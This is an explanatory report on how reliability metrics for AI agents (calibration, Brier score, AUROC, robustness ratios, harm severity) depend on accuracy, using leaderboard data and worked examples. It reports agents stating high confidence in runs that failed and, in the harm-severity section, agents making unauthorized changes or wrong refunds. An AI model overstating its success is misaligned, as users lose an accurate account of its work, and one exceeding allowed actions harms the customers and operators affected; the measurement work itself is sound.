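These correlations shrink when the agents' true accuracies differ widely, as they do on the leaderboards. Clamping also counteracts the negative correlation, because it gives less accurate agents lower scores and so raises the correlation with accuracy. The net effect depends on the number of runs and on which agents are in the sample.

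The published scores don't show a stable relationship between these ratios and accuracy. Calculated from the leaderboards, the rank correlation between prompt robustness and accuracy is 0.45 across the 15 agents on GAIA and 0.02 across the 13 on τ-bench. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on GAIA*, which covers 12 agents, gives a correlation of 0.66 for the average of the three ratios. With 15 agents, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8, so these figures are compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one.

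The biostatistician Richard Kronmal returned to Pearson's problem in 1993 and advised researchers to keep the two quantities separate. They can fit a line that predicts the numerator from the denominator and estimate its intercept from the data, whereas a ratio assumes that the intercept is zero. For agents, researchers would fit a line predicting perturbed accuracy from normal accuracy across many models and use each agent's distance from the line as its robustness score.

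Researchers who prefer a ratio can easily reduce both problems. They can use some of the normal runs to report accuracy and the others as the denominator, so that one lucky result doesn't affect both numbers. They can also leave the ratio unclamped and publish a confidence interval. With five normal runs per task, they can compute a control by dividing the accuracy of one run by the average of the other four. This shows what ratio an unaffected agent would score, and a perturbed ratio means little unless it is clearly lower.

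## Which confidence metrics are free of accuracy?

Confidence metrics also need the agent's own estimate, for each run, of the chance that it succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues ask for this estimate as soon as the agent finishes, while the whole conversation is still in its context. The prompt tells the agent to consider whether it met errors and how clear the task was, then to answer with a number from 0 to 100. Answers up to 20 mean "very uncertain, likely incorrect", and answers above 80 mean very confident. If the reply isn't a usable number, the software estimates confidence from the number of errors in the run.

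More sophisticated methods include reading the model's internal probabilities or having a second model judge the run. The researchers chose self-assessment because users of commercial models usually can't see the internals, and a judge adds cost and delay. Other studies ask for confidence before the task or after every step.

### Three scores from ten runs

Suppose an agent makes ten runs. It reports 90% confidence on five of them, four of which succeed, and 50% confidence on the other five, one of which succeeds. Its accuracy is 50%.

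Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Researchers sort runs into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of runs in each bin. Here the gaps are 90 − 80 = 10 points and 50 − 20 = 30 points, so the error is 0.20. Princeton's calibration score is 1 minus this, or 0.80. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. For these runs, the RMS error is 0.22.

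Discrimination, or AUROC, is the chance that a random success got higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counted as half. The five successes and five failures form 25 pairs. The success has higher confidence in 16 pairs, the two tie in eight, and the failure has higher confidence in one, so AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. A score of 0.5 means that confidence ranks runs no better than chance.

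The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. It is 0.21 for these runs. Lower is better, so Princeton reports 1 minus the Brier score, which is 0.79 here.

All three metrics are variation independent of accuracy. An agent with any accuracy between 0 and 100% could get a perfect score on each metric by reporting 100% confidence on every success and 0% on every failure, or the worst score by doing the reverse. But real agents come nowhere near either extreme, so the formulas' full range is a poor guide to how the scores behave in practice.

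### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

In their study of safety benchmarks, Ren and colleagues compared calibration metrics with accuracy on the same questions. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, accuracy had a correlation of 95.5% with the Brier score but only 20.1% with RMS calibration error. Across 44 image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. Results were similar on other question sets.

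The reason becomes clear when the Brier score is split in two. Take all the runs on which an agent reported confidence c, and let q be the share that succeeded. Their average squared gap is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The average of (c − q)² over all runs is the calibration term, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The average of q(1 − q) is the refinement term, which is small when, at each confidence level, almost all runs succeed or almost all fail. For the ten runs, the calibration term is 0.05 and the refinement term is 0.16, for a total of 0.21.

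If an agent reports the same confidence every time, q equals its accuracy, a, and the refinement term is a(1 − a). Suppose Agent A always reports 60%, Agent C always reports 90%, and both are perfectly calibrated. Neither agent's confidence helps identify which runs failed, yet 1 minus the Brier score is 0.76 for A and 0.91 for C.

A skill score removes this advantage by comparing the agent's Brier score with that of a forecaster who always states the agent's accuracy:

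skill = 1 − Brier score / (a(1 − a))

Agents A and C both get a skill score of 0. The agent with the ten runs gets 1 − 0.21/0.25 = 0.16. If an agent reports its true success rate on each task, its skill score equals its intraclass correlation (ICC). Agent B, which always succeeds or always fails on a given task, could therefore score 1. A and C could score above 0 only by detecting how a particular run had gone.

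Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error for comparing models. They accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single model, since the model's accuracy stays the same. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its actual confidence. If A reported 100% instead of 60%, its Brier score would worsen from 0.24 to 0.40.

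The 95.5% figure may not apply to agents. The refinement term a(1 − a) is largest at 50% accuracy and falls on either side, so an agent that succeeds 20% of the time and always reports 20% confidence scores 0.84, higher than the 0.75 scored by an agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50%. Ren and colleagues' version of the Brier score avoids this reversal because it sums the squared errors for every answer option. With four options, a calibrated model scores worst when it guesses, at 25% accuracy, and its score improves steadily as accuracy rises.

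An agent with low accuracy can still have a good Brier score if its confidence is also low. Princeton HAL lists Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on τ-bench as 20.5% and 1 minus its Brier score as 0.38. If Haiku had reported 20.5% confidence on every task, it would have scored 0.84, the same as an agent with 79.5% accuracy that always reported 79.5% confidence. Haiku scored much lower because it was badly overconfident.

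Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score for their predictability dimension, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score. They chose it because it rewards both calibration and discrimination. An agent with 70% accuracy that reports 95% confidence on its successes and 30% on its failures scores 0.97, while an equally accurate agent that reports 70% on everything scores 0.79. Calibration error would rank the second agent higher because it is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is useless for deciding which runs to check. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy. The skill score would still rank the first agent higher, without giving accurate agents an advantage.

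### Overconfident agents

Skill scores and calibration scores still depend on accuracy when agents are overconfident. The table shows what happens if A and C report 100% confidence on every run.

| Agent and stated confidence | Calibration score | AUROC | 1 − Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 60% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0 |
| C, always 90% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0 |
| A, always 100% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.67 |
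| C, always 100% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.11 |

An agent that always claims certainty has a calibration score equal to its accuracy. If agents A and C both claim certainty on every task and C succeeds more often, C gets the better score. That score correctly reflects that C's claim is closer to the truth, but C is no better than A at judging its own work.

Real agents often behave like this. On τ-bench, Princeton HAL lists calibration scores of 0.52 for an agent with 50.0% accuracy and 0.46 for one with 44.6%. Across 13 agents, the calibration score differs from accuracy by 0.07 on average and never by more than 0.14. (Wrong answer keys make this worse, and the best calibration score on Princeton HAL's uncorrected version of the benchmark is 0.74, compared with 0.93 on the corrected one.)

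When an agent is overconfident in every bin, calibration error equals average confidence minus accuracy. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, reports that halfway through their runs, agents had an average confidence of 77.05% and a success rate of 30.77%. The difference is 46.28 points, and the calibration error was 0.4629. By the end, confidence had fallen to 64.99% and the error to 0.3422, which again matches the difference between confidence and success rate. If accuracy had risen by ten points and confidence had not changed, the error would have fallen by about ten points.

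Publishing average confidence beside accuracy shows whether better calibration came from higher accuracy or from a change in confidence. Scale AI did this for OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The December 2024 version of o1 had 8.0% accuracy, 93% average confidence and an RMS calibration error of 83%. For o3, the figures were 20.3%, 55% and 34%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by about 50 points, 12 from higher accuracy and 38 from lower confidence, so most of the improvement came from a change in how the models rated their answers.

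Calibration is also fairly easy to correct without changing the agent. In the ten-run example, replacing every 90% with 80% and every 50% with 20% would reduce the calibration error to zero. AUROC would stay at 0.80 because the order of the runs would not change. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tried such a correction on 554 placement decisions by GPT-4.1, of which 53% were correct. Average confidence fell from 97% to 53%, calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16, and the Brier score from 0.44 to 0.27. AUROC changed little, from 0.64 to 0.62. Even after the correction, the skill score was about −0.09, so a constant forecast of 53% would have scored slightly better.

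Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibration error also depends on the number of bins and how researchers draw them, and that these choices can change which method looks best. Small samples also inflate calibration error. With 26 runs in one bin, A would show an average error of about 0.08 and C of about 0.05 even though both are perfectly calibrated, because their observed success rates vary by chance.

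### Is AUROC any better?

In principle, AUROC doesn't depend on the success rate. It measures the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. If the confidence distributions for successes and failures stay the same, doubling the number of successes doesn't change that chance.

The printed Princeton formula counts only pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence, so ties get no credit. A and C would score 0 instead of 0.5 if each always reported the same confidence, and the agent with the ten runs would score 0.64 instead of 0.80. Ties are common because agents often give round numbers. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses the standard formula, which gives ties half credit. Princeton's software probably does the same, since the published scores rarely fall much below 0.5 even for agents whose confidence hardly varies.

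AUROC is unstable when an agent has few failures. If confidence carries no information and there are 26 runs, the standard error is about 0.12 for an agent with 60% accuracy and 0.19 for one with 90%. With 130 independent runs, these fall to 0.05 and 0.08, although repeated runs of one task are not fully independent. For an agent that fails once in 130 runs, the standard error is 0.29, because the score depends on the confidence it reported on that one run. The published τ-bench scores range from 0.42 to 0.75, and many could easily be chance variation around 0.5.

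AUROC also depends on the mix of tasks, as the ICC does. If C's benchmark gains 100 harder tasks, as in the ICC example, and C correctly reports 90% on the old tasks and 10% on the new ones, its AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.90, even though C still can't tell a good run of a task from a bad one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates that ability from telling easy tasks from hard ones by also computing AUROC within each task, comparing only successes and failures at the same task. C would score 0.5 on that version. However, tasks on which every run succeeds or every run fails drop out, so a very consistent agent like B has no within-task score.

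Run length can mislead in a similar way. An agent that has already taken 40 steps often fails, so the step number alone helps predict failure. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a forecast based only on the step number. A high AUROC is therefore most informative when the confidence beats such a simple forecast.

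### Calibration up, discrimination flat

Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were noticeably better than older ones at estimating how often they succeed (calibration). The models' ability to pick out the tasks they would fail (discrimination) improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than their predecessors. The researchers suggest that agents can judge their performance more easily on τ-bench because the simulated customer's replies give them some idea of how they are doing.

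The next table gives each metric's rank correlation with accuracy, calculated from the τ-bench scores above and from Princeton HAL's scores for GAIA.

| Metric | GAIA, 15 agents | τ-bench, 13 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 − Brier | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Skill score | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| AUROC | −0.21 | 0.55 |

The Brier score also tracks accuracy among agents, mainly because of overconfidence. The least accurate agent on GAIA, with 12.9% accuracy, scores 0.49, but would have scored 0.89 by reporting 12.9% confidence every time. Overconfidence also explains why the skill score helps little here. The skill score corrects for the refinement term, but the penalty for overconfidence still shrinks as accuracy rises. Only three of the 15 agents on GAIA and two of the 13 on τ-bench have a skill score above zero, and one of the three on GAIA is so close to zero that rounding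 could account for it. For all the others, always predicting the agent's average accuracy would forecast its results better than using its stated confidence.

Of the four metrics, only AUROC lacks a strong correlation with accuracy on both benchmarks. With so few agents, a correlation of −0.21 is consistent with no relationship, and one of 0.55 is barely distinguishable from zero.

Princeton University's *Key Findings* treats the improvement in calibration as evidence that "intentional optimization works". That may be right for GAIA, where one agent has a calibration score of 0.81 but is only 33.2% accurate. An equally accurate agent that always claimed certainty would have scored 0.33. On τ-bench, where calibration scores nearly equal accuracy, higher accuracy alone could explain much of the gain.

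Calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. For example, say an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds on 60. It fails on 20 in obvious ways, such as being unable to open a file, and on another 20 that it mistakes for successes. It reports 20% confidence on the obvious failures and 90% on everything else. Its developer then fixes the obvious failures, so the agent succeeds on those tasks and reports 90% confidence on them too.

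| | Accuracy | Calibration score | 1 − Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| After | 80% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

AUROC can fall once the easy-to-spot failures are gone, even if the agent judges the remaining failures exactly as before. Nobody has shown that this happened on GAIA. Still, a falling AUROC doesn't prove that an agent has become worse at judging its own work, though it does mean that the user gets less warning about the failures that are left.

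Other studies also find overconfidence nearly everywhere, while discrimination varies a lot. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to discriminate better than a review afterwards, despite using less information, but the difference was not always significant. Prompting the agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best calibration. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tests agents that control a physical or simulated body, AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.93 across eight models and several kinds of self-assessment. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking but needs recalibration before it can be used as a probability.

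In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, but newer and larger models were generally no better, except within the Claude family. The researchers also gave ten models 499 longer software repairs and asked for their confidence after each tool call. Only four had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing than after the first step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the rest.

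### Acting only when confident

In selective prediction, owners use confidence to decide which runs to accept and which to hand to a person. Coverage is the share of runs the owner accepts, starting with the most confident, and risk is the share of accepted runs that failed. In the ten-run example, accepting every run gives a risk of 50%, and accepting only the runs with 90% confidence gives coverage of 50% and a risk of 20%.

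The area under the risk–coverage curve averages risk over all levels of coverage, and it depends heavily on accuracy. If confidence carries no information, risk is the same at every coverage, so the area is 0.40 for A and 0.10 for C.

In 2018, Yonatan Geifman, Guy Uziel and Ran El-Yaniv proposed subtracting the smallest area possible at the same accuracy, which an agent reaches when it is more confident in every success than in every failure. This area is 1 − a + a ln a, where a is accuracy, or 0.09 for A and 0.005 for C. The excess is 0.31 for A and 0.09 for C, so the two agents still score differently because of their accuracy, even though their confidence is equally uninformative.

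Jeremias Traub and colleagues proposed a different correction in 2024. They replaced risk with the share of all runs that the owner accepts and that then fail. This stops the few most confident runs from having an outsized effect on the area, which was their main concern. The new area equals

(1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

With uninformative confidence, this area is 0.20 for A and 0.05 for C. Rescaling it so that uninformative confidence scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1 removes the effect of accuracy, but the result is just 2 × AUROC − 1. Rescaling the original area in the same way also gives both A and C a score of 0, and it keeps that area's emphasis on the most confident runs.

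The unscaled area is still useful for choosing between agents, because an owner cares about the failures that get through. C's confidence doesn't help separate its failures from its successes, but its risk is 10% at any coverage. The agent with the ten runs has a risk of 20% even when it skips half its tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues' curves agree with the AUROC scores. On GAIA, skipping low-confidence tasks could modestly reduce most models' failures. On τ-bench, most curves looked no different from random skipping, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

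Good discrimination isn't enough if an agent has to decide for itself when to act. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one coding task. Success paid $1, failure cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The researchers chose tasks so that a model had an even chance of solving each one. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident, kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate, and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half the contracts. Its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. It could already rank the tasks to some extent, and accepting fewer contracts let it profit from that ranking.

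## Does it help to compare agents at equal capability, or only on tasks they can do?

Researchers can also keep a metric's formula and change what they compare. They can compare an agent only with others of about the same accuracy, or count only the tasks and runs where a bad result seems to reflect unreliability rather than a lack of skill. But how they choose those agents, tasks or runs can make the results depend on accuracy again.

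### Distance from the usual line

Suppose one image classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on photographs from a new source, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but it has lost 14 points while the first has lost 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this pair to argue that accuracy on the original photographs is a confounder, because it raises accuracy on the new ones whether or not a model is robust.

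They tested 204 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and fitted a line through the 78 that had no special training for robustness. The line gives the usual accuracy on the new photographs for any ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its distance from that line:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy predicted by the line

Statisticians call such a distance a residual. An ordinary model has a residual near zero however accurate it is.

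The researchers fitted the line on logit axes, because a straight line on plain axes can predict accuracies above 100%. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that, for ImageNet, a straight line explains 98.4% of the variance on plain axes, 99.6% on logit axes and 99.5% on probit axes. The probit converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve (0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90%).

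*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) offers a reason for the straight line. Suppose each model has a single level of skill, s, and the difficulty of the photographs follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty, a model's accuracy on the probit scale is

(s − μ) / √(1 + σ²)

A new set of photographs changes μ and σ but not s, so accuracy on one set is a linear function of accuracy on the other. Under this assumption, a model can fall off the line only if its skill differs between the two sets. But the good fit may be partly coincidental. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that two joined line segments on untransformed axes fit almost equally well.

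*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives a fitted line that predicts a model's average accuracy on several altered versions of ImageNet from its ordinary accuracy. The logit of the predicted accuracy is 0.76 times the logit of ordinary accuracy, minus 1.49. For a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, the logit is 1.39, so the line gives −0.44, which is a predicted accuracy of 39.3%.

| Ordinary accuracy | Predicted accuracy on the altered sets | Predicted divided by ordinary |
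|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23.5% | 0.39 |
| 80% | 39.3% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 54.5% | 0.61 |

All three models are exactly typical, so their effective robustness is zero. A perturbation ratio would still rank the most accurate of them as the most robust. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy that reached 45% on the altered sets would have an effective robustness of 5.7 percentage points.

Taori and colleagues found that most supposed gains in robustness disappeared under this test. The main exceptions were models trained on much larger and more varied data, and even these usually gained only a point or two on new photographs. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 models and several other kinds of image in *Accuracy on the Line*. For many of these kinds of image, training longer, using a bigger model or adding more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but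 not off it. So in these cases the residual separates robustness from the usual ways of raising accuracy.

### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues also found datasets where no single line fit all the models. Models that identified tumors in tissue samples with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. On photographs of wild animals, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Whether one of these wildlife models counts as robust therefore depends on which group's line it is compared with.

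Later studies found more exceptions. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the relation stays curved even on probit axes when the data contain misleading cues, such as a background that usually, but not always, appears with a certain object. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) also reports probit plots without a clear line. In 2023, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues questioned comparisons between models with different training data. CLIP, a model trained on web images and captions, lies far above the ImageNet line, but ImageNet photographs differ from its training data. When Shi and colleagues controlled for accuracy on test sets that covered both kinds of training data, CLIP's advantage shrank.

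Agent researchers have far fewer models to fit a line to. The Princeton study tested 15, from three companies. An invented example with calibration scores shows how much a single agent can affect the fitted line. The third column uses a line fitted to the first four agents, and the fourth column uses a line fitted to all five.

| Accuracy | Calibration score | Distance from the four-agent line | Distance from the five-agent line |
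|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.54 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 0.56 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 60% | 0.66 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| 70% | 0.84 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| 90% | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.11 |

The agents with 40% and 70% accuracy tie until a very overconfident fifth agent is added to the group. One is then below average for its accuracy and the other is far above average for its own, although neither agent has changed.

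The residuals are uncorrelated with accuracy only among the agents used to fit the line. For the first four agents, the correlation between accuracy and the residuals from their own line is exactly 0. When the fifth agent is included without refitting the line, the correlation is −0.79. A leaderboard that keeps an old line will have this problem with each new generation of models, while one that refits the line will keep changing old scores.

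A metric can have zero correlation with accuracy and still depend on it. The agreement rate, for example, can fall and then rise as accuracy increases. The best-fitting straight line may then be flat, in which case subtracting it removes none of the dependence. A metric with a U-shaped floor, such as outcome consistency, needs a curved baseline.

Noise in measured accuracy causes a subtler error because it flattens the fitted line. If chance accounts for a fifth of the variance in measured accuracy, the slope will be about a fifth too small. Suppose a metric truly rises by 0.01 for each point of accuracy. An agent 20 points more accurate than average should score 0.20 higher, but the fitted line predicts only 0.16, so the agent's adjusted score is 0.04 too high just because it is more accurate. Running more tests, rather than adding more models, reduces this error.

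### Matched agents

Matching compares only agents with about the same accuracy, such as agents A and B at 60%, so it doesn't require a line. These comparisons can reveal large differences. The tumor models were equally accurate at familiar hospitals, but their results at a new hospital differed by up to 45 points.

Two agents matched on measured accuracy may not be equally capable, because the measurements contain error. For an agent like A, accuracy over 130 independent runs has a standard error of about 4 points, so two agents that both score 60% could easily differ by several points in true accuracy. The error is also systematic if the agents come from groups with different average accuracy. Suppose one developer's agents average 75%, another's average 45%, and an agent from each scores 60%. The first developer's agent has probably been unlucky and the second's lucky, so the first is still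 likely to be more capable.

Matching also discards many agents, and the best agent on a leaderboard may have no match. Researchers can instead equalize accuracy by choosing different tasks for each agent, as Barkan and colleagues did when they gave each model coding contracts that it had an even chance of completing. But this gives stronger models harder tasks. If a strong model takes more varied actions or misjudges its work more often, the harder tasks may be the reason.

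Comparing one model with and without a method is usually cleaner, since most other things stay the same, but the method may change accuracy too. Taori and colleagues therefore pair effective robustness with relative robustness, which is the accuracy on new photographs with the method minus the accuracy without it.

A typical model from the earlier table has 80% ordinary accuracy and 39.3% accuracy on the altered sets. Suppose a training method lowers these to 60% and 30%. The line predicts 23.5% on the altered sets for a model with 60% ordinary accuracy, so effective robustness is +6.5 points. But relative robustness is 30 − 39.3, or −9.3 points, so the user was better off with the original model.

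Something similar happened with models trained on images altered to fool them. On a test that used the worst of several nearly identical video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points above the line. But among models with the same basic design, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues consider a method useful only if it improves both measures, and none of their models improved both by much.

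For a closer match, a developer can save copies of the original model during training and compare the changed model with an earlier copy that has the same accuracy. This shows whether the method did anything that stopping training early would not have done.

### Questions that every model should get right

If a question is easy enough, a lack of skill can't explain a wrong answer. Accuracy on such questions would then measure reliability, with no need for a correction.

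Errors in the answer key are the first obstacle. Suppose a test has 1,000 easy questions, and the key is wrong for 20 of them. If one model makes 5 real mistakes and another makes 15, they will score about 97.5% and 96.5%. The second model fails three times as often, but the scores differ by only one point, and a developer may blame the remaining errors on the test.

In 2025, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues proposed "platinum" benchmarks to solve this problem. They took questions from fifteen popular benchmarks, corrected the wrong answers and removed the ambiguous questions. Leading models still made mistakes on the cleaned versions, including on elementary math word problems. Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. For instance, when asked which of two events came second, some models tended to name the first. A mistake like that can recur on every run, so a model can be perfectly consistent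 on easy questions and still get them wrong.

Agent benchmarks need cleaning at least as much. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Using only the clean tasks raised accuracy and improved calibration but did not reliably improve consistency or robustness.

Google DeepMind released a test of easy questions on November 24, 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions in text and images, arranged in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam uses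 single questions without tools, so it tests models rather than agents.

The main score is the share of families in which a model gets all four questions right on all four attempts, or 16 out of 16. Of the 18 models tested, the top five answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and all five reached 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. On the main score they averaged 85.8%. The best, which Faisal identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

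Kelly and colleagues define the reliability gap as the difference between these two scores over four attempts. It ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points. For the 12 models they highlight, the any-success score is between 98.5% and 100%, so the gap adds little information beyond the main score.

Like pass^k, the main score depends heavily on accuracy. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly will pass 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families if its mistakes are scattered at random, and up to 97% if they all fall in a few families. The leading models' average is closer to the upper figure, so their mistakes must be fairly concentrated. Agent C, with a 90% success rate on every question, would pass 18.5% of families, almost the same as the lowest score among the 12 highlighted models (18.6%).

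The exam is therefore a way to make accuracy mean something different, and it works only if the questions really are within the models' ability. There are several reasons for doubt:

- One success in four attempts is weak proof of skill. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will be right at least once in four attempts 94% of the time.
- The questions are easy for people. Kelly and colleagues trace 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A model that can't see the steam lacks a skill, even if a child has it.
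- The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. If every model had a 1% chance of failing, a question would survive this filter 18% of the time. With a 10% chance, it would survive 88% of the time.

The filter makes the exam unsuitable for estimating how often models fail on easy questions in general, and it puts the five models at a disadvantage because the questions are ones that some of them have already missed. The reviewers also required failures to have "shock value", which favors absurd-looking mistakes over important ones.

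ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a model called ResNet-50 had misclassified, shows how such a filter can distort comparisons. The filter made the set hard for models like ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A.

Google plans to keep the exam difficult in much the same way. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that a public contest offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong. The contest will help find weaknesses, but scores on different versions of the exam won't be comparable.

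### Tasks that each agent has solved before

A researcher could use only the tasks that an agent has solved at least once. This avoids having to judge which tasks are easy, but it favors lucky runs. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time on every task and makes five runs of each. It will solve about 41% of the tasks at least once, and its success rate on those tasks will appear to be 24%, because the tasks it never solved were left out.

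The researcher can fix that error by using two runs to choose the tasks and three others to score them, which brings the agent's expected score back to 10%. But this doesn't make different agents comparable, since each has its own list of tasks. A weak agent's list will contain mostly easy tasks, so a strong agent may look less reliable because its list also includes hard ones.

### Counting only successful runs

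The same thing happens when a metric uses only successful runs, as Princeton's dashboard does for action sequences and as the first version of the paper proposed for costs. Suppose an agent makes 10 tool calls on half its runs and 50 on the rest, and always fails on the long ones. Every successful run takes 10 calls, so its resource consistency is a perfect 1. If its developer then gets the long runs to succeed without changing the number of calls, successful runs average 30 calls with a standard deviation of 20, and the score drops to 0.51.

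Capability can also change which tasks count toward an agent's score. For example, a benchmark might have 60 easy tasks, on which costs vary by 20% of their mean, and 40 hard tasks, on which they vary by 80%. Two agents have identical costs on every task, but one solves only the easy tasks and the other solves them all. If the score uses the average variation over solved tasks, the weaker agent gets 0.82 and the stronger one 0.64.

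Medical researchers face this problem when they measure quality of life among survivors. A drug that saves the sickest patients can lower the average, because without it those patients would have died and been left out of the measurement.

Comparing the two agents only on the 60 tasks that both solved correctly gives each a score of 0.82. This works well for two agents, but on a leaderboard with many, the tasks that all of them solved may be few and very easy. Averaging separately over easy and hard tasks keeps more of the data, if every agent has enough successes in each group.

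### Harm severity

Harm severity is the Princeton metric that relies most on conditioning. A language model checks each task's record for broken rules, such as an unauthorized change or a wrong refund. Each task with violations gets a weight based on its worst one, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The score is 1 minus the average weight over only the tasks with violations.

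Rabanser and colleagues do this to separate how bad violations are from how often they happen. Compliance, the share of tasks without a violation, covers how often. The separation has an awkward result when a developer fixes only minor problems. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and has low-severity violations in 16 and high-severity ones in 4, and its developer then eliminates all the low-severity ones.

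| | Compliance | Harm severity score | Combined safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| After | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |

The agent is safer on 16 tasks and no worse on any, but its harm severity score falls from 0.60 to the lowest possible value because its remaining violations are all severe. The score, though calculated correctly, doesn't measure whether one agent does more harm than another.

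The combined score avoids the selection problem because it covers the same tasks for every agent. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtract the result from 1. The product equals the average severity over all 100 tasks, counting tasks without violations as zero. Before the fix, the total severity is 16 × 0.25 + 4 × 1 = 8, or 0.08 per task. After the fix, it is 0.04 per task.

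But the combined score brings back the frequency of violations, which can overlap with accuracy. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which will often leave the customer database in the wrong state and so fail the task. A more accurate agent would then look safer partly because the two metrics count the same mistakes.

The harm severity score also becomes unstable as agents improve. With one violation in 26 tasks, it can only be 0.75, 0.5 or 0, and with none it is undefined. The researchers also chart the average number of violations at each level of severity, which avoids both problems. In the example, low-severity violations fall from 16 to 0 per 100 tasks while high-severity violations stay at 4, which readers would not mistake for a decline.

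## Do published reliability scores tell us more than accuracy does?

Princeton's dashboard lists each agent's accuracy beside its reliability scores, so anyone can check how closely the two correlate. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models: six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and four from Google. The oldest is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Each model attempted the 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 clean τ-bench tasks, with further runs for the reworded instructions, tool faults and changed formats. The first version of the study alone took about 500 complete passes through a benchmark.

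The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero where they could. Six of the 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are reasoning models, which don't offer that setting. They ran on their makers' defaults, so they had a source of randomness that the others lacked.

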